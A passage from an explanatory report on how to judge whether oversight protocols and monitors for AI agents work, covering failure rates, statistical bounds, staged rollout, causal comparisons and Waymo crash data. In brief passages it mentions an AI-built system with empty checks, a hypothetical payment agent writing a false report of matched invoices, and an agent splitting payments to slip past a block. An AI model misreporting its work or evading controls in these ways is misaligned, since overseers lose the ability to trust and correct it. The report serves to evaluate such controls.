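| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days, and the operating system also blocked the tools meant to find out why |

Wu considers false content the most dangerous type because it looks like normal output to the user. For example, a payment agent that had lost its connection to the bank could write a convincing report that all the month's invoices matched.

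A person reading the assistant's messages found roughly 70 per cent of the failures, often by noticing something odd, such as a shallow summary or a missing report. Others were found when the software ran on its intended computer, or when the system reviewed its own checks and output. The assistant's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure they caught would never have become one of the 22 incidents. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by deliberately introducing a fault and noticing that a new check didn't report it. The payment company could test its own alarms by occasionally sending the monitor a request it should flag.

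Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Wu added new checks afterwards and judged that, in 13 of the 15 cases, they would have blocked at least half of the failure's recurrences. Records of past failures were therefore much more useful for preventing repeats than for predicting new kinds of failure.

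The study has serious limitations, most of which Wu acknowledges. It covers one system on one computer with one owner, who may have been unusually attentive. Wu classified the incidents with an AI model, Claude, which had also helped to build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. Nobody outside the project checked the classification. Wu accepts that observers could reasonably disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent failures. Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days, but the same paper describes a shorter outage, of nine hours, during which three separate alarms failed. Most importantly, the study includes only failures that somebody found, so it misses any that were still hidden in June. It is good evidence that failures can escape thousands of automatic checks, but not of how often this happens elsewhere.

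### From observation to enforcement

A company doesn't have to let a new protocol block payments on its first day. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend four stages:

1. **Observation.** The system logs the agent's actions in a standard form and blocks nothing.
2. **Shadow mode.** The protocol decides what it would do with each action, but nobody enforces the decision. Reviewers examine cases where it differs from existing practice.
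3. **Selective enforcement.** The protocol allows or blocks actions in well-understood cases and sends unclear ones to people.
4. **Broad enforcement.** The company extends the protocol to more kinds of action once it understands the protocol's decisions, the load on reviewers and how to handle incidents.

Shadow mode makes adjudication easier because the protocol doesn't change the outcome. If the payment monitor flags a request but the money goes out anyway, the company can later see whether the supplier received it. However, some of those payments will be thefts, so the company should keep its old manual checks running. When those checks stop a payment, staff again have to work out what would have happened if it had gone through. Shadow mode also can't show how thieves or staff will react once the protocol starts blocking payments.

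The company can also use the log to test later changes to its rules. It can run the proposed rules on last year's requests and list every payment that they would newly allow, block or send to a person. This requires the original inputs and the version of the rules that applied at the time. The test does not show how the agent would have responded to a different decision. For example, if the new rules had blocked a payment, the agent might have split it into smaller ones.

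Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their gate on artificial cases and constructed legal scenarios. The four-stage sequence is sensible advice, but they didn't take a company through it, and their results don't show that it works better than a different one.

### Measuring how the protocol runs

During shadow mode and afterwards, the company needs to know how much work the protocol creates and how often it interferes with legitimate work. Tallam defines the *escalation rate* as the share of all actions that the protocol sends to a person for approval, and the *false-deny rate* as the share of blocked actions that a correct policy would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues add a *false-allow rate*, the share of all actions that the protocol wrongly allowed.

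These rates have different denominators, so they can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example also flags 10,000 harmless requests. Staff examine all 10,080 flagged requests and block 120 of them, 80 harmful and 40 harmless.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate, counting only the monitor's flags | 10,080 of 1,000,000 requests | 1% |
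| False-deny rate | 40 of 120 blocked requests | 33% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 40 of 999,900 harmless requests | 0.004% |
| False-allow rate | 20 of 1,000,000 requests | 0.002% |
| Miss rate | 20 of 100 harmful requests | 20% |

Readers need to know the denominator of a false-allow rate, because the company could truthfully advertise a rate of 0.002 per cent even though the monitor misses one theft in five.

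The choice of denominator also affects the results of *VeriWeave Govern*. In a test with 150 constructed scenarios, the gate never allowed an action that two human annotators would have blocked or sent for review, but it sent 30 actions to review that both would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide by all 150 scenarios and report a false-review rate of 20 per cent. But the annotators would have allowed only 80 of the actions, and the gate sent 37.5 per cent of those to review.

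Tallam would keep the escalation rate within a target range instead of minimizing it. A very low rate may mean that risky actions are going through without review, while a high one exhausts the reviewers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also suggest tracking how long requests wait and which reasons for review recur. If half the flags come from one supplier that often changes banks, the company could set up a separate check for that supplier and leave reviewers more time for the rest.

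### Who must keep and report records

The EU AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

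These duties depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, citing Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, give the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Solozobov gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the United States, California and New York have laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

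None of these laws is likely to cover the theft of the payment company's $18,400. Paying suppliers isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the company doesn't develop advanced models. If it wants the supplier of its monitor to keep logs, announce new versions and report failures at other customers, it will have to put those duties in the contract.

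## How much failure-free operation supports how strong a claim?

Suppose the payment company goes through a year of its log, checks a sample of the payments the monitor allowed, and finds no missed fraud. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many harmful requests the monitor received.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the monitor's miss rate, the chance that it lets a harmful request through. The chance that it catches *n* harmful requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run would be very unlikely if *p* were high, so it counts as evidence against high values of *p*. The usual convention is to rule out every value that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies

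(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For claim 2, *p* is 1 in 10,000, so for 95 per cent confidence the monitor has to catch about 30,000 harmful requests without a miss. For 99 per cent, the number is about 46,000.

| Harmful requests caught without a miss | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
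|---|---|
| 5 | Below 45% |
| 50 | Below 5.8% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Only harmful requests count towards *n*. If the log covers 50,000 requests and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it contains about 50 harmful requests. Catching all of them supports only the claim that the monitor's miss rate is below about 5.8 per cent. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier examples, the same log contains about five harmful requests and the bound is 45 per cent.

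If the company uses all 50,000 requests as *n*, it gets an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 on the false-allow rate, not the miss rate. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, even a monitor that never flagged anything would have a false-allow rate of only 10 in 100,000.

Even if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a company with a million requests a year would wait 30 years for 30,000 harmful ones.

A good monitor can also easily fail a zero-failure test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate claim 2 allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of catching 30,000 requests in a row. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a monitor would need a miss rate of about 1 in 585,000. The tester can make passing easier by allowing one miss in about 47,000 requests, or two in about 63,000, but has to choose the number of allowed misses beforehand. Otherwise a tester who found a miss could keep extending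 the test until the monitor passed.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that each harmful request is an independent trial. If a tester makes 30,000 fraudulent invoices from 300 templates, changing only the names and amounts, the monitor may catch or miss all the copies of a template together. The test then provides evidence closer to that of 300 independent trials, which would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent.

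The formula also assumes an unchanged monitor and a stable operational profile, since the miss rate can change with either.

Finally, the bound holds only if staff notice every miss. If they discover only a fraction *d* of the misses, it becomes roughly 3/(*dn*). For example, if they discover one miss in four, 30,000 requests with no known misses show only that the miss rate is below 1 in 2,500. And if the company counted a request as harmful only when the monitor flagged it, the monitor would have a perfect record by definition.

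Independent testers avoid this last problem because they know which of their own requests are harmful. At a tenth of a second each, 30,000 test requests take only 50 minutes to run, so the hard part is writing 30,000 frauds that are realistic and different enough from one another.

### Limits for very reliable systems

Claim 2 is modest compared with a common regulatory requirement for aircraft, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. That limit is sensible because, as *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

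It is much harder to show by testing that software meets such a requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure would give a poor estimate of the rate.

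Engineers can also remove faults as they appear and project the improvement forwards. When Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs, the projected time to reach the aircraft requirement was still impractically long for every program. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

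Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less.

They also worked out what a clean run alone says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, the chance that software which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours is

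*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

For an observer without strong prior beliefs, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more and a 10 per cent chance of running for 9,000 more. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have completed a billion. An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must believe before testing that the chance is already close to even.

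The best-known calculation concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule *p* ≈ 3/*n* again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

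For injuries and crashes, which are far more common, a few million miles without one would be enough. The same driving record can therefore be good evidence about crashes but almost no evidence about deaths. Similarly, a year of the payment company's records would probably provide a lot of evidence about false alarms but very little about large thefts.

Testing may still be practical for some demanding claims. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their aircraft requirement falls to 16 days. They warn that such systems are unusual and that checking whether each answer was right can take longer than running the test.

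In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper and say that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. They therefore give more weight to other doubts, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. They also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

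### "Proven in use" in safety standards

Safety standards recognise past operation as evidence under the name "proven in use". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that such arguments are part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also provides for them. According to Salako and Muhammad, they come under its requirements for establishing confidence in existing software components.

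IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and SIL 4 is the strictest. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) takes SIL 4 to mean no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a system that acts only when called on. Claim 2 sets essentially the same limit for the payment monitor, counting each harmful request as a demand. By the zero-failure formula, supporting SIL 4 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 demands without a failure.

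*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although according to Part 7 it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. The two positions are compatible because running 30,000 test demands may be practical, whereas a billion hours of testing is not.

A service record is less likely than a planned test to satisfy the formula's assumptions. Suppose a supplier says its fraud monitor has worked well for years at 200 companies. The buyer would need to know how many harmful requests the monitor faced, whether all the companies used the version now on sale, whether their invoices resemble the buyer's, and whether they would have noticed and reported a miss. If the supplier doesn't know how many harmful requests the monitor faced, the buyer has no *n* to put into the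 formula, however many years and customers the supplier cites.

Careful development doesn't supply the missing evidence either. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what reliability they could claim for a system based on its developers' use of the standard's recommended practices.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound doesn't take into account what the company knew before the run, which might include outside testers' findings about the monitor or the supplier's good record with similar products. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and then update the prior with the results of the run.

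Classical 95 per cent confidence means that a monitor with a miss rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so well. Bayesian 95 per cent confidence instead means that, given the prior and the run, the miss rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit.

The difficulty is in choosing the prior, because nobody can justify a separate probability for every possible miss rate. Analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve. If the data contain few failures or none, the answer can depend heavily on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support. Zhao and colleagues developed a version of it for self-driving cars. For the payment monitor, it would work like this:

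1. The company states its claim, that the miss rate is no higher than *p* = 1 in 10,000.
2. It states what it believes before the run. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the monitor meets a stricter engineering goal, *ε* = 1 in a million. This prior confidence is *θ*.
3. It finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief. For a clean run, that prior allows only two possibilities. With probability *θ*, the miss rate is exactly *ε*, the worst that the goal allows. With probability 1 − *θ*, it is just above *p*, which makes the claim false but gives the monitor the best chance of a clean run that a false claim allows.
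4. It updates these two probabilities with Bayes' theorem. After *n* harmful requests without a miss, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With *θ* at 90 per cent, the company reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 7,550 harmful requests, a quarter of what the zero-failure bound requires. The 50 harmful requests in the earlier log would raise its confidence only from 90 to 90.04 per cent.

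| Prior confidence that the monitor meets the goal | Harmful requests needed without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7,550 |
| 50% | About 29,700 |
| 10% | About 51,900 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. They set an engineering goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and asked how many miles without a death would show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation gave 275 million.

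The method is therefore only as reliable as the figure for *θ*. Raising *θ* from 10 to 90 per cent cuts the required evidence to about a seventh, so a supplier has a strong incentive to be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues would look at similar systems that passed similar checks and base the figure on the fraction that later turned out to be as good as the checks suggested. For cars, they suggest the figure could rest on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A payment monitor has no such backup, so the company may struggle to defend 90 per cent.

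A clean run of any length cannot support a claim of a miss rate below the engineering goal, *ε*. The assessor has given no reason to expect anything better than *ε*, so the least favourable prior gives no probability to lower rates. To claim 1 miss in 10 million, the company would need separate evidence for a rate that low.

A prior is also conservative only for the question it was chosen to answer. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for confidence in a limit differs from the one for the expected failure rate. If the payment company reused the prior above to estimate its average losses from theft, the estimate could be too low.

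The method requires much more evidence when there have been failures. Zhao and colleagues worked through a case with 43 deaths, about what one would expect over 5 billion miles from cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The classical calculation required 5 billion miles, while the conservative one required 79 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence in the goal.

### After the first failure

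Once a monitor has made a mistake, it matters whether the log records which kind it was, a false positive or a false negative. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much this matters for their self-driving car's monitor, using its total failure rate, the share of its decisions that are either false positives or false negatives.

Suppose assessors want 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, and start out 90 per cent sure that it is no higher than 1 in a million. While the monitor makes no mistakes, the distinction between the two kinds of failure does not affect their confidence. They reach 95 per cent after about 7,550 decisions, as in the payment example, but the monitor then allows a dangerous movement.

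What happens next depends on a further belief about how good any monitor can be. Salako and Muhammad compare two versions of it:

- The monitor is imperfect, so its total failure rate is above some tiny minimum.
- Each kind of failure has its own tiny minimum, so the monitor must sometimes make both.

Under the weaker belief, a good monitor might make only false positives. The least favourable prior puts all of the assessors' 90 per cent confidence on that possibility. A single false negative then rules it out, so their confidence that the monitor meets the limit drops to zero, and no number of later correct decisions can restore it.

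Under the stronger belief, even a good monitor must occasionally allow a dangerous movement, so the failure is very surprising but not impossible. If each kind of failure has a minimum probability of 1 in a billion, the assessors' confidence falls from 95 to about 0.02 per cent. Their evidence that no monitor can be perfect helps that confidence recover, and it returns to 95 per cent after roughly 116,000 more correct decisions, 15 times the original run.

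Salako and Muhammad used far stricter targets. Their assessor began 90 per cent sure that the failure rate was at most about 1 in 9 billion, and set a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of failure. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who knew which kind of failure it was needed about 10¹³ more correct decisions. An assessor whose log recorded only "failure" appeared to need about a thousandth as many. Nobody could collect either amount for a real car, but the comparison shows how a vague log can make a monitor look better.

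A conservative method does not make up for poor records, because its guarantee covers only the evidence and the model that the assessor used. If the records omit the kinds of failure, the assessor can still preserve the guarantee by calculating the confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

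Few people think a monitor could be incapable of one kind of mistake, but Salako and Muhammad point out that the drop to zero can occur simply because the assessor lacks the evidence to rule this out. They suggest looking for that evidence in the records of comparable systems. For instance, tests of pedestrian detectors have repeatedly found both false alarms and misses, even in the best detectors. The payment company could probably find similar records for fraud monitors, so it should be able to justify a minimum for each kind of failure. It should also check how much its answer changes if the minimum is ten times lower.

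### When a longer clean run lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent, and even slight doubt about this can change the result greatly. In Salako and Zhao's model, a system has an overall failure rate, but one failure can make the next more or less likely. Failures might cluster because bad weather lasts for many miles, or because a mistake corrupts a program's memory. A payment monitor's misses could cluster because a thief who finds a trick that works will keep using it.

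A simplified version of one of their examples shows what can happen. Before the run, assessors consider three possibilities:

- With 75 per cent probability, the monitor misses 1 harmful request in 100,000, and the misses are independent.
- With 20 per cent probability, it misses 1 in 10,000, and the misses are independent.
- With 5 per cent probability, it misses 1 in 10,000 on average, but the misses come in one unbroken series. The chance of a clean run is then 99.99 per cent, whatever its length.

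The assessors want to know whether the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is true only in the 75 per cent case. The table compares their confidence with that of colleagues who are certain that misses are independent and assign all the remaining 25 per cent to the 20 per cent case.

| Harmful requests caught without a miss | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 5% chance of clustering |
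|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% |

At first, the clean run is evidence mainly against the monitor with frequent independent misses, so confidence rises in both columns. As the run gets longer, it also becomes evidence against the good monitor. If its misses are independent, a monitor that misses 1 request in 100,000 should miss about five in 500,000, so a run with none is unlikely. Clustered misses could easily produce such a run, because they leave long stretches with no failures. A fault in the test that hides the misses would produce the same result.

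Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in their model with two kinds of failure. Their assessors wanted to show that fewer than 1 decision in 100 was wrong, and were already considerably confident that the system met a goal of 1 in 10,000. If the assessors had any doubt about independence, their confidence eventually fell towards zero as the failure-free run grew longer.

In practice, most people who saw 500,000 perfect results would conclude that the monitor was better than its engineering goal, not that it was probably bad. The method doesn't produce this result because the assessors stated only that the monitor met the goal, and the least favourable prior places a good monitor exactly at the goal. The fall is best understood as a warning that the stated beliefs no longer fit the data. The assessors would then need evidence for a lower miss rate, or against clustering, before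 more testing could help.

Isolated failures can provide the second kind of evidence. If a monitor misses a request and then catches the next ones as usual, its misses probably don't come in long runs. In some of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system with a few isolated failures eventually justifies more confidence than one with none, although each failure also increases the testing required.

Confidence doesn't collapse if the system might have no faults, because a fault-free system would produce a clean run of any length. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear protection system that assessors think has a 70 per cent chance of being fault-free. If they also see a 5 per cent chance that its failures come in clusters, their confidence would rise with each success but level off at about 93 per cent. More testing would never raise it to 95 per cent, because a fault-free system and one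 with rare clusters of failures would both keep producing clean results.

This exception can't apply to the payment monitor, since nobody expects a machine-learning model to catch every fraud. It might apply to the gate, which is simple enough for engineers to hope that it has no faults, and a proof could support that hope.

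## Did the protocol cause the good record?

Even a gate with no faults may not reduce losses. Claim 3 is that the company loses less with the protocol than it would without it. A year with few losses has at least four possible explanations: the gate may have stopped thefts, the agent may rarely have requested a bad payment, thieves may have targeted other companies, or the company may have losses it has not yet discovered.

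### How losses can fall when a gate does nothing

Suppose the company installs its gate on 1 January. In the previous year, thieves changed the bank details on ten large invoices and took $20,000 each time. Over the next year, they try five more times. A busy manager signs for all five payments without checking them, so the gate sends the money. By the end of December, suppliers have complained about four of the five.

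| | Year before the gate | Year with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted thefts | 10 | 5 |
| Thefts the gate stopped | No gate | 0 |
| Thefts the company knows about | 10 | 4 |
| Recorded losses | $200,000 | $80,000 |

Recorded losses fell by 60 per cent, but the gate didn't stop any thefts. Attempts halved because the police had arrested a gang, and one theft wasn't recorded.

Companies also tend to install a gate after an unusually bad year, which makes an improvement likely even if the gate does nothing. If thefts average six a year and vary only by chance, a year with ten thefts will be followed by a year with fewer about 90% of the time. A useful gate can also look harmful. If attempts rose from 10 to 30 and the gate stopped half of them, thefts would still rise from 10 to 15.

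The gate's effect is the difference between the company's losses with it and the losses the company would have had over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second figure. Staff can reconstruct what would have happened to individual payments the gate blocked, but this leaves out thieves who learned about the gate and didn't try. The company therefore needs something to compare itself with.

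### Four ways to make the comparison

The weakest design compares the company before and after it installed the gate. Anything else that changed around the same time could explain the result, as the arrests did above.

In a matched comparison, the company compares its own payments with others of similar size, country and type of supplier that were made over the same period without a gate, perhaps at a sister company. Arrests would then affect both groups. But the company can match only on what it has recorded. If the sister company has more careful managers, the comparison will mix the effect of their work with the effect of the gate.

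In a staggered rollout, the company installs the gate in some offices first and uses the others for comparison until their turn comes. Suppose ten offices get the gate in January and ten in July. Over the first six months, average losses fall from $10,000 to $6,000 in the offices with the gate and from $10,000 to $7,000 in those without it. Since losses fell by $3,000 without the gate, the better estimate of what it saved is $1,000 per office, rather than the $4,000 a before-and-after study would give. This assumes that losses in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the gate, which is doubtful if managers chose the worst-hit offices to go first.

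Random assignment removes the managers' choice. The company draws the ten offices by lot, so careful managers and tempting targets are equally likely to end up in either group. It should assign whole offices instead of single payments, because a thief whose first invoice fails could send another and hope that it avoids the gate.

Even with random assignment, having few thefts limits this evidence, just as it limits a failure-free record. If the gate were useless and there were five unrelated thefts, all five would still happen in offices without the gate one time in 32. Random assignment also doesn't correct counting errors, so someone who doesn't know which offices had the gate should look for missed thefts in both groups in the same way.

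### A governor for an AI agent

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reports a before-and-after study of Governor, a program that watches an AI agent's actions and warns the agent when it seems stuck. Governor labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. If the agent explores 12 times in a row, for example, Governor adds a message to the next prompt telling the agent to change its approach. The agent can ignore the message, and Governor doesn't block any of its actions.

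Deng collected 347 runs over eight days in March and April 2026 from an agent system used for programming, web searches and similar work. Governor started on the fifth day.

| | Runs | Tasks completed successfully | Average tokens | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Governor | 101 | 88.1% | 275,000 | 22.2 |
| After Governor, all runs | 246 | 94.3% | 154,000 | 14.0 |
| After, at least one rule fired | 193 | 96.4% | 179,000 | 16.3 |
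| After, no rule fired | 53 | 86.8% | 65,000 | 5.6 |

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points, and the agent used 44 per cent fewer tokens. The model and the system prompt stayed the same throughout, so changes to them cannot explain the improvement. Deng names three explanations that remain: the tasks may have changed, the user may have learned to work with the agent, and other parts of the system may have improved. Governor could have shortened the runs by stopping pointless searches, but easier tasks that week could also have shortened them.

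Chance may also explain the difference. The percentages correspond to 12 failures before Governor and 14 after it. Deng gives no interval for the difference, but one calculated by standard methods runs from about zero to 13 or 14 points. Deng also doesn't explain how all 347 runs could average 8.7 steps when the averages given for the two periods are 22.2 and 14.0. This is impossible unless steps were counted differently.

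In the last two rows of the table, which cover the same period, runs in which a rule fired succeeded almost 10 points more often than the rest. This gap could appear even if the rules had no effect. Most rules need several steps before they can fire, so a run that fails at the third step usually lands in the group where no rule fired. Deng notes that the runs in that group were mostly short tasks whose failures came early.

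A rule that did nothing could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs end before step 12 and 80 last longer, and that eight of the short runs and four of the long ones fail. A rule that fired at step 12 would appear to raise the success rate from 60 to 95 per cent even if it had no effect. Deng did find that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time, and then switched off Governor's original rule against long runs.

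Governor also compares runs with and without each warning to adjust its own thresholds, so this bias could affect the rules as well as the evaluation. A fairer test would wait until a rule was about to fire, then show or withhold the warning at random. Deng agrees that a randomised test would give stronger evidence. Even that test would measure completed tasks, not harm, so a payment agent that sent money to a thief might count as a success.

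### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a much larger comparison, with human drivers as the baseline. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact.

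| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. But the intervals don't account for errors in the human baseline, so the result depends on how well Waymo constructed that baseline.

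Waymo's researchers started with police reports and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where the taxis operate, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. Suppose a city centre has six injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have two. If people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is three. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving there should be compared with a rate of five, so a fleet with four crashes per million miles is doing better than human drivers, even though its rate is above their average. The payment company could use the same method if, for instance, its gate handled an unusually large share of foreign suppliers.

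People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. They did not adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, and any unreported human crashes in those categories would make the comparison less favourable to Waymo than it should be.

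The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This treats both sides equally, but it would miss a crash in which a Waymo taxi stopped suddenly and caused two other cars to collide.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

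The institute found that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the gap shows how much the choice of outcome and baseline can matter. The institute's researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they considered across all companies.

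Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, not of better driving software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although the study doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of Waymo's sensors.

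Waymo defends the average driver as the right baseline for measuring its effect on current roads. It would also like to compare its taxis with professional or fully attentive drivers, but says there is no suitable public data on how far they drive and how often they crash. That is a reasonable reply, but the results therefore don't show whether Waymo is safer than a good taxi driver. Crashes are also more common late at night, and Waymo admits that it can't match the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

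Another objection, that 271 million miles is tiny compared with the trillions that Americans drive each year, is weak. Waymo shows with earlier data that almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and that the uncertainty interval barely changes once the human baseline exceeds 100 million miles.

A more serious concern is that the whole comparison relies on mileage figures that Waymo volunteers. According to IIHS, federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 paper, avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. It finds that the results point the same way as the earlier mileage studies, in which crashes at intersections fell the most, but the method can't show how often the cars crash overall.

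Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that combined statistics can serve as public relations and draw attention away from unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Adding more miles to the record doesn't address this problem, because a system with a low average failure rate can still have a rare and alarming fault that engineers could fix.

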